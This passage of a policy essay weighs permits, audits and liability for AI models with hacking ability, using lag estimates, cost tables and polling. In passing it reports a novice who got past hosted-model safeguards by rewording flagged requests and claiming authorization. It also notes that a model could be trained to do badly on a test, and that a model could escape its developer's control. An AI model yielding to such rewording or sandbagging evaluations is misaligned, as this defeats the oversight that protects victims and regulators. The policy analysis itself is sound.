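The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and Moonshot gave up some capability to achieve this. But without the cuts, the extra training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of those points. Most of the hacking ability apparently came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

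The cuts achieved their stated aim of keeping K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which attackers could already download. K3.1 Pro would have passed that model at 90.5%, but the cuts left it at 81%. They protect hospitals very little as long as DeepSeek's model is available, because attackers can use it instead. Someone could also train the released model on the missing material, though it isn't known how much that would cost.

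### What five months would buy

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find a new class of flaws in hospital software and gives it only to vetted defenders. If open models trail by five months, the defenders have at most about 150 days to finish three jobs before others can download a similar model. The job durations below are invented.

| Job | Days needed | Finished by, with steady access | Finished by, if locked out for the first 30 days |
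|---|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaws | 40 | Day 40 | Day 70 |
| Write, test and publish the fixes | 35 | Day 75 | Day 105 |
| Install the fixes in most hospitals | 60 | Day 135 | Day 165 |

With steady access, the defenders finish 15 days before attackers can download an equally good model. If an order like the one in June locks the defenders out for the first 30 days, they finish 15 days after that model is available. The length of the gap matters just as much. With a four-month gap, they would be too late even with steady access, and with a seven-month gap, they would finish in time even if they lost the 30 days.

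In June, the American members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, nearly a tenth of the 148 days before an open model caught up. Glasswing's first members had been finding roughly 5,000 serious flaws a month, so two weeks without the model would delay the discovery of about 2,500. The harm was probably smaller than that suggests, because defenders still had older models and could spend the time fixing flaws they had already found. Foreign members were locked out for longer, so they benefited much less from the head start, although they could still install fixes that others had made.

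The table is too optimistic in one respect, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM 5.3 security fixes for Firefox that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add that the model worked without human help in an offline test, and that the webpages it made could read a visitor's files. The same approach failed against Chrome.

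In the hospital example, attackers with an older open model could therefore start work on attacks on day 75, when the fixes come out. Hospitals that wait until day 135 to install the fixes would be exposed for two months, and requiring a permit for the newer model would not help them. Cutting the installation time from 60 days to 10 would protect them more than another month of restricted access.

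### Why the delay may shrink

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps a company catch up faster. The company can keep the answers that work and skip most of the trial and error it would otherwise need to solve hard problems.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using Fable's best answers this way to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation, presumably because Fable's classifiers blocked the hacking answers Moonshot would have wanted. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 had scored 32.2% in tests by the British and American governments, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

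If that explanation is right, restricting a hosted model also keeps rivals from copying the restricted answers. But this benefit may not last long, because distillation may help a company most at the start. About three months after K3, K3.1 Pro more than doubled its score on Moonshot's test, and Moonshot attributes the new model's gains across many fields to a large increase in trial-and-error training.

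Falling costs also shorten the delay, because an attacker has to pay to run a model after downloading it. AISI compared two models on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Cheaper computing also lets more companies train strong open models.

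### Skilled attackers and novices

Skilled attackers can get more out of a weaker model because they can break a job into pieces, notice when the model is wrong, and finish the hard parts themselves. Uren describes security researchers who use open models well short of the frontier to find security flaws. He thinks such models already speed up experts' attacks but can't yet run whole campaigns unaided. Requiring a permit for the best model would slow these attackers somewhat but probably not stop them. Foreign intelligence services, the users Lutnick warned about in his June letter, have the most skill and the most money to spend on substitutes.

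The most informative evidence about novices is a single case. Uren summarizes an OALABS Research report on a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies, although he seems to have known little about hacking. For example, he edited his résumé on the server he was attacking from. His requests were vague, and AI models filled in the rest, from finding weaknesses to writing the attack code.

However, he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are hosted models with safeguards. They flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around this by rewording the requests and insisting that he was authorized. The case is better evidence for vetting users than for giving up on restrictions, since checking his employer might have stopped him when the safeguards didn't. Uren believes he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model, which is plausible, although he didn't do it.

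AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on both easy and hard tasks. This measures what the model can do by itself, not what a novice can do with it. A controlled trial could give some novices an open model and others a restricted one, then count the attacks each group completes in a test network, but no such trial seems to be public. Until there is one, it is reasonable to guess that permits hinder novices more than experts. Missouri's experience with handgun permits also suggests that some people never find another source when a law closes the easiest one.

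### Licensing the publication of weights

The most direct reply to the objection is to require a license for open models too. An American license could have kept Ergo off the internet, but attackers would have downloaded K3.1 Pro instead, which is about three months ahead. A license that only the United States enforces would delay attackers only if an American company were about to release the strongest open model.

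China could do more, but its draft export controls would be lenient toward open-source releases. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, expect approval to be automatic, though they note that some observers think the government could later use the same rules to restrict China's AI industry. They also describe a US order that keeps DeepSeek out of civilian federal procurement. The order may keep government offices from relying on DeepSeek, but it doesn't stop criminals from using its models.

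Licensing publication would also deprive defenders of some models they could use. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. They could both be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can use an open model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

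### Controls on hosting and computing power

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, enough to fill the memory of ten 140-gigabyte chips. Few novices own that much hardware, so most would pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Governments could require those companies to check customers and block dangerous requests, much as Anthropic does.

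Developers have some influence over hosting companies as well. TechInformed reports that K3's license requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Moonshot could in principle use that agreement to require safeguards. The requirement doesn't cover companies that run the model only for themselves, and criminals would ignore it.

A skilled attacker could rent the ten chips and install the model. Businesses routinely rent that much computing power, and a company that rents out bare machines may not see what its customers run on them. Hosting controls would therefore work best against novices, and they would weaken as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

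Controls on advanced chips act earlier, by making it harder for rival companies to train strong models. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues' newsletter. China's shortage of computing power may partly explain why Chinese models trail. It evidently didn't stop Moonshot from coming within about two months of Fable 5.1 on general ability, although Kratsios alleges that the company had access to restricted Nvidia chips. If he is right, better enforcement might lengthen the delay for the next model, but it would do nothing about K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded.

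### Agreement among states

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the developers of most leading open models. It could be narrow, for example by barring companies from publishing a model above a certain hacking score until nine months after the first closed model reached that score. In the hospital example, defenders would then have about 270 days instead of 150.

Such a rule would be fairly easy to check, because anyone can download a published model and test it. Moonshot's cuts suggest that at least one Chinese company sees a reason for restraint, and Chinese hospitals need time to install fixes too. But a breach would be permanent, since neither government could recall the weights. The two governments would also have to agree on the test, and a company could pass by training its model to do badly on it.

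American restrictions could make an agreement harder to reach if they keep applying to allies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that countries cut off from the best American models have a strong incentive to build their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers. If several of them succeed in building their own, an agreement between the United States and China would no longer cover enough of the companies that could publish a dangerous model.

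## Should access to dangerous capabilities require a permit?

A permit that keeps a capability from attackers for only five months could still be worth having if it prevents enough harm in that time. Supporters rarely set out the whole argument, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Some AI capabilities can lead to mass harm.
2. Developers don't bear the full cost of that harm, so they take more risk than the public would accept.
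3. Punishment after the fact comes too late.
4. Officials can tell which models or users are dangerous.
5. A permit requirement prevents more harm than it causes.

Many critics of permits accept that AI could do serious damage. They mostly doubt that officials can recognize the dangerous cases, or that a permit would do more good than harm.

### How much harm could a model do?

Two days before the June order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if badly made. He thinks Mythos has already shown the danger in cybersecurity and that biological risks may follow soon. The policy framework Anthropic (2026) published that month lists four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

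Companies can gain from such warnings. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic uses frightening scenarios as marketing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the data scientist Ben Lorica puts the odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side".

Even a small chance of a very large loss can justify precautions, as it does with nuclear reactors. The evidence of danger is now fairly strong for hacking, because government testers have watched models attack simulated company networks. For biology, the public evidence comes mostly from developers' own tests, so outsiders have more reason to be unsure.

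These risks also require different permits. Vetting users can keep a ransomware gang from using a model that writes attacks, but it doesn't prevent a model from escaping its developer's control. Addressing that risk would require a permit to release the model, or even to develop it.

### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose a developer can release a model today or spend another month on its safeguards. Releasing it today would earn the company an extra $300 million and be worth $400 million to its customers. It would also add a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. That loss exceeds the combined benefit of $700 million, so society as a whole would be better off if the company waited. But if a court would make the company pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected liability is $100 million, and it has an expected gain of $200 million from releasing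 the model today. These numbers are invented.

Developers do have other reasons to be careful. A major attack would hurt a company's reputation and probably bring stricter laws. Anthropic put up with customers' complaints about Fable's broad safeguards and its data retention. Companies have even asked for regulation. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls this abnormal for an industry.

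Those requests are some evidence for the premise, though. A company that wants rules that also bind its competitors may be willing to take more care but afraid of losing customers if it does so alone.

However, this premise supports liability as much as it supports permits. If the company in the example had to pay the full $100 billion, it would wait the extra month even if no permit were required.

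### Is punishment too late?

Damages can't undo a pandemic, and no company could pay for the harm. The government has to act before harm on that scale occurs. It also has to act before a developer releases a model's weights openly, because nobody can recall them afterward.

The premise is weaker for hacking with a hosted model. Most attacks are separate crimes, so the developer can learn from the first few and change its safeguards, and the government can order the model offline. But Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected to the June order partly because it came after the release and disrupted customers everywhere. Refusing permission before the release would have inconvenienced them less.

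A decision before release can also come too early. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it ships because of something its maker does, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A hosted model is more like the bank's product, because new jailbreaks, tools and uses keep changing the risk. They conclude that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". If they are right, a permit can't rest on a single test before launch, and officials or auditors have to keep watching the company afterward.

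### Can officials recognize a dangerous model?

Amodei acknowledges two classic objections to regulation. One, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei thinks these were good reasons to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

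Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. Lawmakers have often used the computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above that threshold were especially likely to be dangerous. Also in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by computing for longer after the user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

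Even counting the operations is hard. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, and someone has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. Developers also use models to write training data for other models, and it is unclear whether that computing should count. Companies would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them under the threshold.

A law could instead apply only to models with dangerous abilities. But then a developer that doesn't check whether its model can help with a pathogen won't learn that it needs a permit. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such a law would discourage the research that the public now relies on to learn about these dangers.

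Definitions written by officials can also cover the wrong people. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement, added controls on "intrusion software". Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's findings, recalls in her post for Luta Security that the wording was broad enough to cover reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that eventually won exemptions for defenders, but the renegotiation took years, which would be much too slow for AI.

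She thinks the June order made the same mistake. The researchers had asked Fable to "fix this code", and she argues that removing the ability to answer that request would make the model worse at repairing software. This is a strong argument against banning the ability altogether, but a weaker one against restricting the later step of writing a working attack, which fewer users need.

Some of these problems shrink if the law decides separately who must test and who passes. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those numbers are poor measures of danger, but they only decide who must run the tests. Every covered developer would have to test for all four risks, so none could avoid the rules by choosing not to test. A developer could still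 test halfheartedly, which is why the framework adds an independent evaluator with access to the company's best models.

No test will be complete. OpenAI admitted when it previewed GPT-5.6 that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". Officials can probably recognize a model that repeatedly writes working attacks on hospital software in tests, but they would struggle to rank two models that are both slightly worrying. This favors setting a high bar for refusing a permit and writing the law so that officials have to make few close calls.

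### When the costs exceed the benefits

A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what the last premise depends on. Suppose reviewing a model delays its release by a month, which costs its users $200 million, and one model a year is dangerous enough to do $10 billion of harm. If reviewers catch it, they prevent only 60% of the harm, because some attackers switch to another model.

| Permit law | Models reviewed | Chance of catching the dangerous one | Cost of delay | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
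|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 20 | 50% | $4 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| Broad, with better tests | 20 | 80% | $4 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Narrow | 5 | 50% | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |

In this example, reviewing fewer models helps more than improving the tests. But if the dangerous model isn't among the five, the narrow law costs $1 billion without preventing any harm.

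People who get around the permit reduce the benefit further. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the June controls, notes that nothing in them stopped an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. It argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that officials can inspect, and that a hosted model has none. This overstates the problem, because the developer sees every request and can close an account. But a permit holder could forward answers too, and the developer might not notice if the requests looked like ordinary work.

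The table also leaves out drawbacks that are harder to put in dollars, including harm to defenders and the power a permit gives officials and large companies.

### Defenders who have to wait

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the open letter against the June order, and nearly 150 people eventually signed the letter. He told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". OpenAI similarly complained that its own restricted preview kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners.

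These complaints are mainly about restrictions that gave defenders no working way to apply for access. A permit system that approved a hospital's engineer in two days would hinder defenders far less.

Security researchers don't all reject regulation, either. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, and asks for a "more grounded and transparent process".

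### Would permits protect the largest companies?

Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. A large company can afford lawyers and testers that a startup can't, so it may welcome a costly rule that hurts its smaller rivals more.

That accusation doesn't fit Anthropic's proposal very well, because the proposal's thresholds would exempt any company that earned less than $500 million and spent less than $1 billion. The burden would fall on Anthropic and a few competitors of similar size. The exemption does create a safety risk, though, because a small company with an unusually dangerous model would escape review.

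Large companies could still benefit in less obvious ways, because they would know the officials, help write the tests, and choose among evaluators. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that companies may shop for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign those with good ratings, especially when the stakes are high. Random assignment would help a lot, and its inclusion in a bill is a useful sign that the bill is meant to keep evaluators independent.

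### Political favoritism

A government can use its power over permits to punish companies it dislikes. Cato commentator Londoño argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for AI because models produce expression. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content before allowing its release. Neither shows that such abuses have happened.

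R Street thinks the problem will outlast the current president. Now that one administration has used an export-control order in this way, any later one can do the same to a company it finds inconvenient. R Street also asks why the government didn't restrict GPT-5.5 if the same technique worked on it.

Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers several ways to limit such a power:

- The agency would have to ask a court to impose a penalty or block a model, with faster or temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent.
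- It could act only on listed violations, such as missing reports, a biased evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
- It would have to hold models with equal capabilities to the same standard.

A serious drawback of limiting the agency to listed violations is that it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a model, government scientists who disagreed could do little unless they showed that the evaluator was unqualified or rushed. The limit would better protect companies from officials with a grudge, but it would leave the public more exposed to evaluators' mistakes. Perhaps a court could be trusted to weigh the agency's risk assessment as well as evidence of violations, which would make the limit unnecessary.

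The Center for American Progress accepts a temporary power to restrict models and would also consider letting Congress override the president's decisions. The checks it proposes, including court review, would apply whatever law the president relied on, so an administration couldn't avoid them by going back to export controls.

The risk of favoritism is a stronger argument against secret, informal control than against permits. Londoño calls drug-style approval "deeply flawed" and doesn't want it for AI, but he thinks the current arrangement may be worse. A drug regulator at least has to decide on technical grounds, explain its decisions publicly and hear appeals.

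### Rules on uses and on companies

Lorica would rather apply existing laws to what people do with AI in each industry. That works well for a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications, because the bank is easy to find and wants to stay in business. It adds little against a ransomware gang, which is already breaking the law. Users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive them.

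Rules on uses can also be surprisingly burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. In their example, the rules would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Inspectors could look for dangers that a review of one model would miss, such as a disloyal employee or a poorly guarded training method. They could also notice two models that are dangerous only together, such as a skilled agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weak model that knows about them.

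This is a good way to decide whom to regulate, but Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether those companies should need permits.

### Liability and audits without a veto

SB 1047 would have relied partly on liability. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued any developer whose lack of care caused such harm. The developer, which knows its model best, would have had to decide how much care was enough. Such a rule would be useful alongside a permit, but it can't replace a permit when the potential harm is a pandemic.

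Audits inform the public without giving officials a power they could abuse. OpenAI's June blueprint took this approach, letting government evaluators test a model but not block it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls Anthropic's proposed power to block models "a sharply different answer". Dean Ball supported OpenAI's version in a comment reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He argued that the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system is to have a civilian agency do it and keep most of it unclassified.

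An audit is often enough to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Few companies would want to release a model just after a respected evaluator called it a threat to hospitals, and their customers and insurers could read the report too. But an audit is least effective against the companies that most need to be stopped, because they are desperate or reckless enough to release the model anyway.

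A government power to block falls between an audit and a permit, and Anthropic's framework is closer to this than Amodei's comparison with airplanes suggests. A company that hears nothing from the government has to wait under a permit law but can go ahead under a power to block, so the difference matters most when the agency has a backlog. Under the framework, lawmakers could start with a lighter version and strengthen it as evaluators gain experience. That is sensible for hacking but harder to defend for biological dangers, where one failure may be enough to cause the harm.

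Baird, like Anthropic, wants to act before the design is perfect. She would put independent reviewers inside AI companies right away and have a bipartisan commission work out what the government's role should be.

### How far apart are the two sides?

OpenAI has changed its position several times. Sam Altman endorsed licenses in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring prior approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). In June 2026 he argued against required approval again and asked Congress for more money for testing (Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026)). Later that month OpenAI accepted the government's limits on GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step".

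By September, OpenAI wanted "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", along with shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. These would amount to a permit requirement if a company had to pass the evaluation before deploying a model, but only to an audit if it just had to complete the evaluation.

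Anthropic has been more consistent. On the day of the order, it repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei wrote to Congress again around the start of December, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

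Hashim also thinks licensing might be necessary, because private companies shouldn't decide what risks everyone else has to bear. He called the June action "the worst version" of licensing, though the White House denies that it has any form of licensing.

Cato remains the clearest opponent of approval before release among these groups, but it too wants a statute. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects Democrats to propose heavy rules and President Trump to threaten a veto, and hopes the result will be a light law that deals with the main dangers. Almost nobody outside the administration defends leaving the matter to private phone calls, so the disagreement now is over whether the law should let anyone block a release.

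### What the public wants

Most Americans support review before release. In June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system "found to pose a risk". A poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favored a formal government review (Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*).

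Questions like these are easy to agree with because they mention a danger but no drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did mention a drawback, and 86% still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". However, 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear which goal people would put first. An Associated Press poll in October hints that it might be safety. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

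In a 2025 University of Maryland survey, the best test of whether this support holds up against counterarguments, people read the case for and against each proposal before answering. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still wanted certain AI programs to pass a government test before anyone used them (Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Those programs make decisions about things like loans, hiring and healthcare, so the result may not carry over to a model that finds software flaws.

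Support for official control drops when people have to choose who decides. Verasight asked who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. People are also suspicious of the industry's own proposals, which 43% said mainly benefit the companies and 9% said mainly protect the public. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge if a model was safe, 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.
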